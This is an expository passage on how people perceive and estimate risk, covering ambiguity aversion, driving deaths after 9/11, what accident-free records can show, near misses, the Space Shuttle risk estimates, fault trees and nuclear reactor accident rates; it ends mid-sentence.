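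An experiment can make something seem unfamiliar while keeping everything else the same. *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky* (Song and Schwarz, 2009) did this with invented names for food additives. People rated additives with hard-to-pronounce names, such as Hnegripitrom, as more harmful than those with easy names, such as Magnalroxate. They also thought the hard-to-pronounce additives were newer, and this perceived newness statistically accounted for the difference in perceived harm. In a third study, people expected amusement-park rides with difficult names to be both more exciting and more likely to make them sick.

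*If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* (Bahník and Vranka, 2017) found that the effect of difficult names on perceived harm varied strongly with the names used and disappeared with a fresh sample of names. The original experiments had used only a handful of names. If one difficult name happens to sound like a poison, participants will rate it as harmful, and adding more participants will only make the result look more certain. Researchers have to test many names to learn about difficult names in general. There is now little reason to believe that a difficult name by itself makes a substance seem dangerous.

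People with less experience of an activity often judge it to be riskier, and newness may make a danger that people already dread seem worse. But nobody has convincingly shown that newness alone makes something seem dangerous, and familiarity can make people less cautious for reasons that have little to do with the actual risk.

Newness has a clearer effect after an accident. Slovic argued that people treat an accident as a signal of what else might happen. A train crash can kill many people without much changing how others see trains, because people already know roughly how often trains crash. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but many people took it as a sign that experts did not understand or control the technology. This reaction can be reasonable. If a railway has had 1,000 crashes, one more barely changes the estimate of its risk, but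 the first serious accident in a new kind of plant may show that the original estimate was far too low.

### When people avoid unknown odds

People can also dislike a choice because they don't know its probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person wins a prize by drawing a ball of a chosen colour. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black.

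No single set of probabilities can justify both choices. Let p be the person's probability of drawing red from the second urn. If she prefers the first urn when betting on red, she must think that

p < 0.5

If she also prefers the first urn when betting on black, she must think that

1 − p < 0.5, which means p > 0.5

They can't both be true. She may instead be avoiding the second urn because its odds are unknown, or because she suspects that someone has filled it to make her lose. That suspicion is sensible outside a laboratory, where the person offering an unclear bet often knows more about it than the person taking it.

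Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, found that people's tendency to mark down unknown odds depends heavily on whether they are comparing them with known odds. They asked students how much they would pay for a chance to win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball. Students who priced both kinds of bet offered an average of $24.34 when they knew the proportions of colours and $14.85 when they didn't. Students who priced only one bet offered practically the same amount whether the proportions were known ($17.94) or unknown ($18.42).

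Fox and Tversky proposed that people feel ignorant only when something reminds them of what they don't know. Someone considering a new medicine by itself may not think much about its short record, but the same medicine may seem risky next to one that doctors have used for 40 years. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, repeated this kind of experiment and found that the gap shrank without the comparison but did not disappear, so people may feel some aversion even when they have no known option to compare.

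These experiments are only indirect evidence about danger, because the participants stood to win money and risked no harm. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018), in *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal*, tested losses as well as gains, with likely and unlikely outcomes. They found the usual aversion to unknown odds for gains of moderate likelihood. In the other conditions, people were mostly indifferent to unknown odds or even preferred them. We therefore can't assume from Ellsberg's urns that people always avoid a hazard whose probability they don't know.

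### Whether the public is wrong about risk

Much of the gap between League members' and experts' rankings of risks such as nuclear power may come from the two groups answering different questions. The experts' rankings followed yearly deaths much more closely. Slovic pointed out that when ordinary people estimate yearly deaths, their answers are fairly close to technical estimates, but their ratings of "risk" also depend on other qualities, such as whether people chose the danger and whether it could kill thousands at once. Fischhoff's opponents of nuclear power, for example, had a very bad year in mind.

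This defence works only for the gap in ratings of "risk". It doesn't explain errors that people make when the question is just how many die, and such errors can be large. In the pioneering 1978 study of such estimates, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000, to give them a starting point. Some of that group's typical answers were:

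| Cause of death | Actual yearly deaths | Estimated yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 183 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 564 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 88,838 |

People's estimates rose with the true figures, but they overestimated the rare causes of death and greatly underestimated the common ones, so both sides can cite such data. Disease killed about 870,000 times as many people as botulism, but people estimated a ratio of only about 485.

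Simple ignorance can explain some of this compression. A person who has no idea how many people die of botulism is likely to guess a moderate number, and since the true figure is almost zero, nearly any wrong guess will be too high. The starting figure also affected the answers. Another group, told that about 1,000 people died from electrocution, gave lower estimates overall. The exact size of the errors therefore depends as much on how the question is asked as on what people believe.

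But compression can't explain why people rank causes of death in the wrong order. Diabetes killed about twice as many people as homicide, yet people thought homicide killed almost four times as many as diabetes. They tended to overestimate dramatic causes relative to quiet ones. Combs and Slovic (1979), in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, found a similar pattern in two American newspapers, which printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease. People may have learned the distorted picture from the news, or editors may have printed what readers already found striking.

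Keage and Loetscher also concluded that people judge relative differences in risk poorly, but this part of the result is hard to interpret because participants could hardly have given proportionate answers even if they had known every figure. The activities ranged from walking 27 miles, with about a one-in-a-million chance of death, to climbing Everest, with 12,000 in a million. Participants placed them on a line 800 pixels long. If someone had put Everest at the far end and everything else in proportion, skydiving, at 10 in a million, would have been less than one pixel from the start.

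People care about more than the number of deaths, which is a reason to take dread seriously when a society decides which risks to accept. But when someone has to choose the option least likely to kill her, mistakes about death tolls matter, because her feelings may lead her to choose the more dangerous one.

### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, some Americans stopped flying and drove instead, although driving kills more people per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used this shift to study how dread can lead to deaths. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years, and estimated about 350 extra deaths. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) extended the period to a year and put the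 number at about 1,500, several times the number of people on the four planes.

These figures depend on what would have happened without the attacks, which nobody can observe. An average of earlier years doesn't account for changes in the weather or the economy. *Driving Fatalities After 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) adjusted for such influences and estimated more than 300 extra deaths a month in late 2001, compared with about 120 a month in Gigerenzer's first paper. Both estimates point to an increase, but they differ enough to warrant caution about any single total.

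Researchers also disagree about why more people died. Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, argued that the attacks had made people drive worse. They found that the increase in fatal crashes was concentrated in the Northeast, close to New York, where alcohol and drug citations connected with those crashes also rose. If people died because they were upset, drunk or distracted on journeys they would have made anyway, their deaths resulted from the attacks but not from a mistaken decision to drive instead of fly.

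Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied in *9/11, Act II* by comparing changes in driving and road deaths across the country. Deaths had increased most where people drove more, and driving had increased most in places with more highways and more cars per person. Distance from New York also mattered, but less. This supports the idea that many people drove instead of flying, since stress alone doesn't explain why driving would increase more where there were more highways. Stress may still have caused some of the deaths, especially in the Northeast, and regional totals aren't enough to establish why any particular driver was on the road.

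Even those who switched from flying to driving may not have been foolish, because nobody knew in October 2001 whether more hijackings would follow. In *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks*, Sivak and Flannagan (2003) compared flying with driving on rural interstate highways, the safest American roads. They calculated that attacks on the scale of 11 September would have had to happen about once a month for flying to be as dangerous as driving the same distance. Someone who expected attacks that often had a reason to drive, but for anyone who expected fewer, driving was the more dangerous choice, even if it felt safer.

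## What people learn from a short record without accidents

A walker who meets a strange snake may feel safer because her friend has taken this path every week for a year and never come to harm. The friend's record is better evidence than how frightening the snake looks, but it is weaker than it sounds. If every walk carried a 1% chance of a bite, the chance of 50 walks without one would be

0.99^50 = 0.605

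or about 61%. The friend would probably have nothing to report, even though someone who walked there every week could expect a bite about once every two years.

### How much risk a clean record leaves open

Suppose that each of n trials has the same probability p of an accident and that none occurs. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that the record leaves open, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

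(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without an accident | Upper limit on the risk per trial (95% confidence) | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

If the true risk were above the limit, a record without accidents would occur less than 5% of the time. The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate of the risk, which may be far lower. Fifty walks without an accident are consistent with a 5% risk per walk and also with no risk, and the walker needs other evidence to choose between them.

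The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from one trial to the next. Fifty walks in winter, when snakes are inactive, are almost useless for judging a walk in June. The skater's safe crossings mislead her for the same reason.

A personal record is even less informative when the accident would have been fatal. If 1,000 people each take a 1% risk of death 50 times, about 395 of them die and 605 survive. Every survivor has a perfect record, so the risk is visible only in a count of the whole group.

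### How people choose after seeing a few outcomes

People who read about a small probability tend to choose as though it were larger than it is, while people who have seen the outcomes for themselves tend to choose as though it were smaller. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of parents and doctors who disagree about a vaccine. The parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after getting it. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure, so the doctor may worry less than the parents do.

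Their experiment gave 100 students simple gambles. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The others weren't shown these, but saw two buttons, one for each option, and each press drew a random payoff from that option. They could press as often as they liked before making one choice that counted for money. In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled it. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

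Much of this difference came from how little the students sampled. They typically pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and an outcome with a 10% chance has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, they should see such an outcome twice on average, but 392 will see it once or never and only 323 will see it more than twice. The average is still two because some people see it much more often.

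In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 students saw the loss less often than its true probability implied, and all of them took the gamble. Only 6 of the other 13 students did. The 12 students' choice was sensible given what they had seen. If they made a mistake, it was stopping their search too soon or assuming that an outcome they hadn't seen couldn't happen.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets, covering 45,239 choices from experience by 4,400 people and 31,353 choices from description by 2,208 people. The gap averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, so the first study's 36 points was unusually large. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and much smaller when both options were risky. The choice between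 crossing a doubtful slope and going home is closer to the first kind.

Small samples were again the largest cause of the gap. When people could decide for themselves when to stop, they drew a median of 20 times, and in 36% of cases they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. But small samples don't explain all of it. A gap remained in the 3,681 choices Wulff and colleagues picked out because the frequencies people had seen were within a tenth of the true ones. It also remained in experiments designed to reduce or remove the sampling error, where it averaged 14.8 points but ranged from 3.5 to 26.1.

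Researchers disagree about what causes the rest of the gap. People may give more weight to recent outcomes, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. But of the 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues counted, ten found this effect, nine found none and two found the opposite. The remaining gap may not be specific to rare events, because *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) found that description and experience also led to different choices when each outcome had a 50% chance.

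According to *Self-truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision*, people who learn from experience tend to overestimate how often rare events occur, yet choose as though these events were rarer than they are. A person's stated probability of an accident may therefore be a poor guide to how much risk she will take.

These experiments used small sums of money, so their results may not apply to disasters. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people underweighted a rare outcome less when it was also extreme, although rarity still had the larger effect. People may keep a possible death in mind when they would forget a possible loss of 32 points.

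### When people treat a near miss as a success

Someone who counts only accidents throws away much of the evidence in a record. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm and by luck did not. Suppose that a machine completes 50 operations without an accident but with five near misses, and that about one near miss in five ends badly. The risk per operation is then

5/50 × 1/5 = 2%

The one-in-five figure is itself a guess, but seeing five near misses gives an operator a good reason to worry, which 50 uneventful operations would not have given her.

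People often treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students and NASA staff rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

Another of their experiments tested whether near misses make people take more risk. Participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a severe storm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen later wrote in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011) that about three-quarters of the people who knew the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive, compared with only 13% of those who weren't told this.

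Both groups put the risk at 40%, but those who knew about the earlier escapes were more comfortable with it. The people who chose to drive didn't argue that the risk was lower, although the escapes could have given them some reason to. A rover with a 40% risk in each storm would survive three storms only 22% of the time, so one that has survived several may be tougher than its designers thought.

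Engineers sometimes respond correctly to a near miss. On the first Space Shuttle flight, in 1981, a pressure wave from the igniting boosters buckled struts that supported a propellant tank. Before the second flight, NASA redesigned the system that suppresses such waves. NASA responded very differently to damage in the boosters' seals.

### How tolerated damage became normal

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. Hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights. In January 1986, a seal failed on the Challenger, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), describes how officials had argued that the erosion was safe.

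On one earlier flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when someone cut it three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a safety factor is a margin for unexpected loads or weak materials, and that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. If an ordinary load cracks a beam in a new bridge a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

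Feynman found a similar loosening of standards in the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule seems to have allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two others had run twice as long without failing. When inspectors found cracks in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the rule changed to allow blades to run for up to 1,375 seconds. This removed the twofold safety margin and set the limit at a time when a blade had already cracked. Officials then defended the system by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

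Another weakness of a record with no failures is that its owner can produce the zero by changing what counts as a failure. The 3/n limit then applies only to the kind of failure that still counts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance. Jones summarises her account in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. Each time the seals came back damaged, NASA put the problem through its standard review and classed it as an acceptable risk. People came to expect damage that would once have alarmed them, and they judged the next flight against it.

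The presidential commission had concluded that managers under pressure to launch bypassed the safety rules. Vaughan at first thought so too, but came to believe that they had followed the rules and sincerely thought the risk was acceptable. Her explanation is more worrying because replacing the managers would not change the process that misled them. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of Columbia found much the same pattern. Insulating foam had struck the Shuttle on many flights without disaster, and NASA had kept flying.

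Jones puts more of the blame on the Shuttle's design, which placed the crew beside the rockets without an escape system. He traces this to NASA's decision during the Apollo programme to stop calculating the overall risk because the results were discouraging. The two explanations are compatible, since a more dangerous design produces more warning signs for an organisation to get used to.

Vaughan's account explains well how NASA persuaded itself to make these flights, but it works backwards from the accidents. Organisations also tolerate many departures from a design that never hurt anyone. Without a count of those, we can't tell from two lost Shuttles how often this kind of tolerance ends in disaster.

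### What 24 Shuttle flights could show

The Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger accident. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of a loss at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. Accounts of the official figure vary. In the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA official said the agency's estimate before the accident had been 1 in 10,000.

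Twenty-four flights without an accident were too few to settle the disagreement. The chance of such a record is 79% if the risk is 1 in 100 per flight and nearly 100% if it is 1 in 100,000. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the first flight should have given the managers' figure only a 56% chance after the 24th. At 95% confidence, the record ruled out only risks above about 12% per flight.

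The history of other rockets provided better evidence. An official responsible for launch safety counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for designs whose early problems had been fixed, and that special care could make it slightly better than 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two boosters, so its risk from them would be double the risk from one.

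NASA officials rejected this comparison because the other rockets carried no people. They argued that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Extra care does make crewed flights safer, so they had a reason to lower the estimated failure rate, but they had no data to support lowering it more than a thousandfold. Feynman also pointed out that they were relying on past successes while refusing to count past failures.

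At least one analyst's estimate at the time was close to the rocket record. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) lists a 1982 estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 that relied on engineering judgement. A 1983 estimate that used failure data more put the risk at about 1 in 35.

NASA later estimated what the risk had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied the agency's most complete risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights and two accidents, to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues give her result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A news report on collectSPACE, a space-history website, gives slightly different figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the Challenger accident.

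| Estimated risk of a loss per flight | Source of the estimate | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper end of the 1982 estimate | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 35 | 1983 estimate using failure data | 50% |
| 1 in 12 | Reconstruction, first flight | 12% |
| 1 in 10 | Reconstruction, flights up to the Challenger's | 8% |

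If the reconstruction is right, even the engineers were far too optimistic, and NASA was lucky to complete 24 flights without a loss. The flight record alone can't confirm this. Twenty-four safe flights followed by a loss on the 25th have a probability of 0.79% if the risk is 1 in 100 and 0.80% if it is 1 in 10, so the record through the Challenger accident gives almost no reason to prefer one figure to the other. It is strong evidence against the managers' figure, because the same sequence is nearly 800 times less likely under that figure than under the engineers'.

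The case for 1 in 10 therefore depends on what investigators learned about how the Shuttle could fail. A model built after two accidents may give too much weight to the failures that caused them, but it also includes physical evidence that nobody could have got by counting safe flights.

The reconstruction also suggests that successful flights did not in themselves make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the accidents exposed them. Later in the programme, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam, and Benjamin and colleagues report that the resulting increase in debris strikes raised the total risk by about 80%. The flights before that change were therefore a poor guide to the risk of those after it, even though the Shuttle looked the same.

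### Why familiar slopes can mislead skiers

Skiers in avalanche country also build up long records of success that are weak evidence of safety. A dangerous slope usually doesn't slide when someone crosses it. Suppose a kind of slope slides on one crossing in 200. A skier who makes 50 crossings has a 78% chance of never setting off an avalanche. If she sets none off, she may credit her skill at reading snow, but someone who crossed the same slopes without looking at the snow would have had the same chance.

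Ian McCammon (2004), in *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, studied 715 accidents in the United States between 1972 and 2003. He looked for signs that the victims had relied on mental shortcuts, such as trusting a slope because they knew it. For each accident, he counted the obvious warning signs the group had faced, such as recent avalanches nearby. Of the accidents where the victims' familiarity with the slope was known, most happened on familiar slopes. Groups with advanced avalanche training had gone ahead despite more warning signs on familiar slopes than on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that familiarity cancelled some of the benefit of their training.

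Avalanche courses widely adopted McCammon's findings, sometimes as checklists. But his data covered only trips that ended in an accident, so they can't show whether familiar slopes are more dangerous than others. *Rethinking the Heuristic Traps Paradigm in Avalanche Education* (Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues, 2020) discusses this weakness. Suppose 70 of 100 accidents happen on familiar slopes. If skiers make half of their 100,000 trips to such slopes, the accident rate is 14 per 10,000 trips there and 6 per 10,000 elsewhere, so familiar slopes are more dangerous. If they make 80% of their trips to familiar slopes, the rates are about 9 and 15, so familiar slopes are safer.

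McCammon recognised that people probably ski familiar slopes more often. His comparison of warning signs partly avoids this problem because it measures how groups behaved, not how many accidents they had. But it also leaves out everyone who came home safely. A trained skier who ignores a warning sign on a slope she knows may be careless, or she may know from years of observation that this slope seldom slides even when others nearby do. Even if she is usually right, the data include only the day she was wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would also need to record ordinary trips, noting the warning signs, whether each group knew the slope and whether it went ahead.

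## Why lists of possible failures leave things out

A system that has never run has no accident record, so analysts estimate its risk by listing the ways it could cause harm, giving each one a probability, and combining the probabilities into a total. A danger missing from the list adds nothing to that total, and people are bad at noticing how much is missing.

### How a fault tree works

Suppose an engineer wants to know how likely a new kind of cable car is to crash into the bottom station. She writes the crash at the top of a page and draws branches down to the things that could cause it, which gives her a fault tree. She thinks of three causes:

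- The control computer fails to order a stop, on 1 journey in a million.
- The position sensor puts the station further away than it is, on 2 journeys in a million.
- The main brake and the emergency brake both fail.

She expects each brake to fail on 1 journey in 1,000. The car crashes only if both fail, so she multiplies the two probabilities and gets 1 in a million. Any one of the three causes is enough for a crash, so she adds them:

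(1 + 2 + 1) / 1,000,000 = 4 in a million, or 1 crash in 250,000 journeys

Adding slightly overstates the total, since two causes can occur on the same journey, but with numbers this small the difference is negligible.

Multiplying the two brakes' chances of failure is right only if one brake failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail. If ice jams both brakes on 1 journey in 100,000, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in a million to about 11 in a million, and the total rises from 4 in a million to about 14. Engineers call the loss of both brakes to a single cause a common-mode failure. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

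The engineer can also miss a cause, which makes her total too low if her other numbers are right. According to Slovic and colleagues, the DC-10 airliner failed on several early flights because its designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At Three Mile Island, badly trained operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems and responded wrongly.

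In a large safety analysis of a reactor, EDF Energy used fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail. It then used event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial fault, to estimate how often the core would be damaged.

### How people judge an incomplete list

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice branches missing from a tree of possible failures. They showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Other students saw a shorter tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The researchers told everyone that the named branches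 probably didn't cover every possibility.

The students who saw the full tree gave 39.0 failures in 100 to the three branches that the shorter tree left out, and 7.8 to "all other problems". The students with the shorter tree should therefore have given about 46.8 to "all other problems", but they gave only 14.0. They gave most of the difference to the battery and the fuel system.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. These are the average answers:

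| Failures in 100 due to | Students, full tree | Students, short tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, short tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Starting, ignition and mischief | 39.0 | not shown | 38.1 | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 |

The mechanics also fell far short of the 44.1 they should have given "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved only 16%. But only 16 mechanics saw the short tree and 13 the full one, so the difference may be due to chance. Another group of students, who saw a tree without the battery, fuel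 and engine branches, moved 28%.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened fault tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This matters more for risk analysis, where people want to know the total probability of failure.

The experiment compared the groups' guesses with each other but not with garage records. It shows that at least one group was wrong, but the students with the full tree may have given too much weight to the branches they saw. It is also uncertain why people gave so little weight to "all other problems". They may simply not have thought of the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation and two others, the ambiguity of the branches and the credibility of the story that came with the tree. Someone might file a loose ignition wire under "battery", for example, or trust whoever drew the tree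 to have included everything important. Such trust is reasonable when an experienced mechanic lists the faults of an ordinary car, having seen most of them, but much less so when the list is for a machine that nobody has run.

### Why a cause gains weight when someone names it

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

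P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of a description, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to increase its support. If A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming a possibility may remind people of it or make it seem more important.

Suppose a driver's support for the battery, fuel and engine branches totals 60, and her support for "all other problems" is 10. She gives "all other problems" a probability of 10/70, or 14%. Someone then breaks that branch into the starting system (20), the ignition (16), mischief (6) and anything else (8). Her support for the same causes now totals 50, so their probability rises to 50/110, or 45%, even though the car hasn't changed and she has learned nothing about how often any of these parts fail.

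Unpacking the alternatives has the opposite effect because it increases s(B). An analyst who describes ten ways for a landing to go well but mentions "a crash" only once may make the crash seem less likely than before.

This also means a longer list doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. If they already overestimate a danger, describing it in detail tends to increase the error. Slovic and colleagues give the example of scientists who drew public attention in the 1970s to the remote risks of creating new organisms by recombining DNA. The scientists soon regretted it, because people discussed frightening scenarios so often that many forgot the dangers were hypothetical.

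Later experiments found exceptions to the theory. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that naming typical examples made no difference and that naming unusual ones lowered the judged probability. If "all other problems" becomes "a mouse nest in the air filter, and other problems", the driver may start to think of everything in that branch as unusual. The theory also implies that a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Unpacking a danger often makes it seem more likely, but the effect depends on which examples people see.

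### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear reactors provide a rare chance to compare the total from a fault tree with what actually happened. Analysts estimate how often a reactor will suffer core damage, which is fuel damage so severe that the radioactive material released could seriously affect public health if it escaped from the plant. They count exposure in reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year).

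The best-known early estimate of how often nuclear reactors have accidents comes from the Reactor Safety Study, which the US government published in 1975. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that the study's estimate for 100 reactors was about 0.005 accidents a year, or one every 20,000 reactor-years. After three reactors melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, several researchers counted the accidents that had actually happened.

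| Basis of the figure | Reactor-years per core damage accident |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study (1975) | 20,000 |
| World, three accidents, with Fukushima counted once | about 5,000 |
| American power reactors, one accident (Three Mile Island) | about 3,800 |
| World, six damaged reactors | about 2,600 |
| World, eleven damaged reactors, some of them experimental | about 1,300 |
| Reactors of the same broad type as Fukushima's, three damaged | about 630 |

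All the counts are worse than the prediction, but they differ from one another by a factor of eight, depending on which reactors and accidents the researchers included. The last figure treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, although one tsunami led to all of them. If they count as one accident, the figure becomes 1,900.

The American record alone is weak evidence against the 1975 study. At the study's rate of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there would be a 17% chance of at least one accident in the 3,840 reactor-years that American plants had run. The worldwide record looks like stronger evidence. Six reactors were damaged in 15,400 reactor-years, in which the 1975 rate implies 0.77 accidents. Counting the three at Fukushima as one accident leaves four, and the chance of four or more at that rate would be less than 1%.

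But the 1975 study was about American power reactors, and the four accidents include Chernobyl, which had a very different design. Siu and colleagues, who wrote for the American nuclear regulator, object to this kind of pooling because dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that all reactors are effectively identical and stay the same over time. Reactors differ in their cooling systems, backup generators and exposure to floods and earthquakes. Recent estimates for individual American plants range from one accident in 250,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000. Owners have also changed their plants since the early accidents, partly because of what they learned from them.

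The objection is convincing if the goal is to estimate the risk of one particular plant today. But if analysts exclude each accident because engineers have since fixed its cause, no accident can ever count against their estimates. NASA officials dismissed the failures of uncrewed rockets in much the same way. Pooling also makes more sense as a test of the method than as an estimate for one plant, because it shows whether analysts tend to leave out important causes.

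A 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents gave no figures for those caused by earthquakes or by fires and floods inside the plant. When analysts included these dangers in the mid-1990s, they estimated about one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, twice the 1975 estimate, even though owners had been improving the plants for two decades. By 2016, the estimates had returned to about one in 20,000. Siu and colleagues call the match with the 1975 figure largely a coincidence, and they attribute the decline since the 1990s to both safer plants and better models.

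A 1990 study by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, lists other kinds of failure that analysts were less aware of in 1975, such as failing seals on coolant pumps and links between systems that were supposed to be separate. It also reports that experience had revealed new ways to stop an accident once it had begun. An incomplete analysis can therefore also overstate the risk, by leaving out ways to recover.

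Analysts seem to have done better with the failures they did list. In early studies, experts had to guess how often faults that start accidents would occur, and Siu and colleagues report that these guesses were too high. For four of five types of safety system, calculated reliability was reasonably close to what was observed, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. This suggests that any serious underestimate of risk comes mainly from missing causes and unnoticed links between parts.

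Putting a range around the estimate doesn't solve this problem, because the range usually covers only uncertainty about the numbers in the tree. A committee that reviewed the 1975 study was certain that the study's ranges were too narrow but could not "say by how much", as quoted by Slovic and colleagues. The NRC study advised caution about any estimate below one accident in 100,000 reactor-years. Estimates for new designs now run from one in 500,000 to one in 25 million, which no existing record could confirm. Even if the world's reactors had run for 15,400 reactor-years without an accident, the 3/n rule would have excluded only risks above about one in 5,000.

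### The chance that the analysis is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used this formula to raise a report's estimate of a disaster from one in a billion to one in a million:

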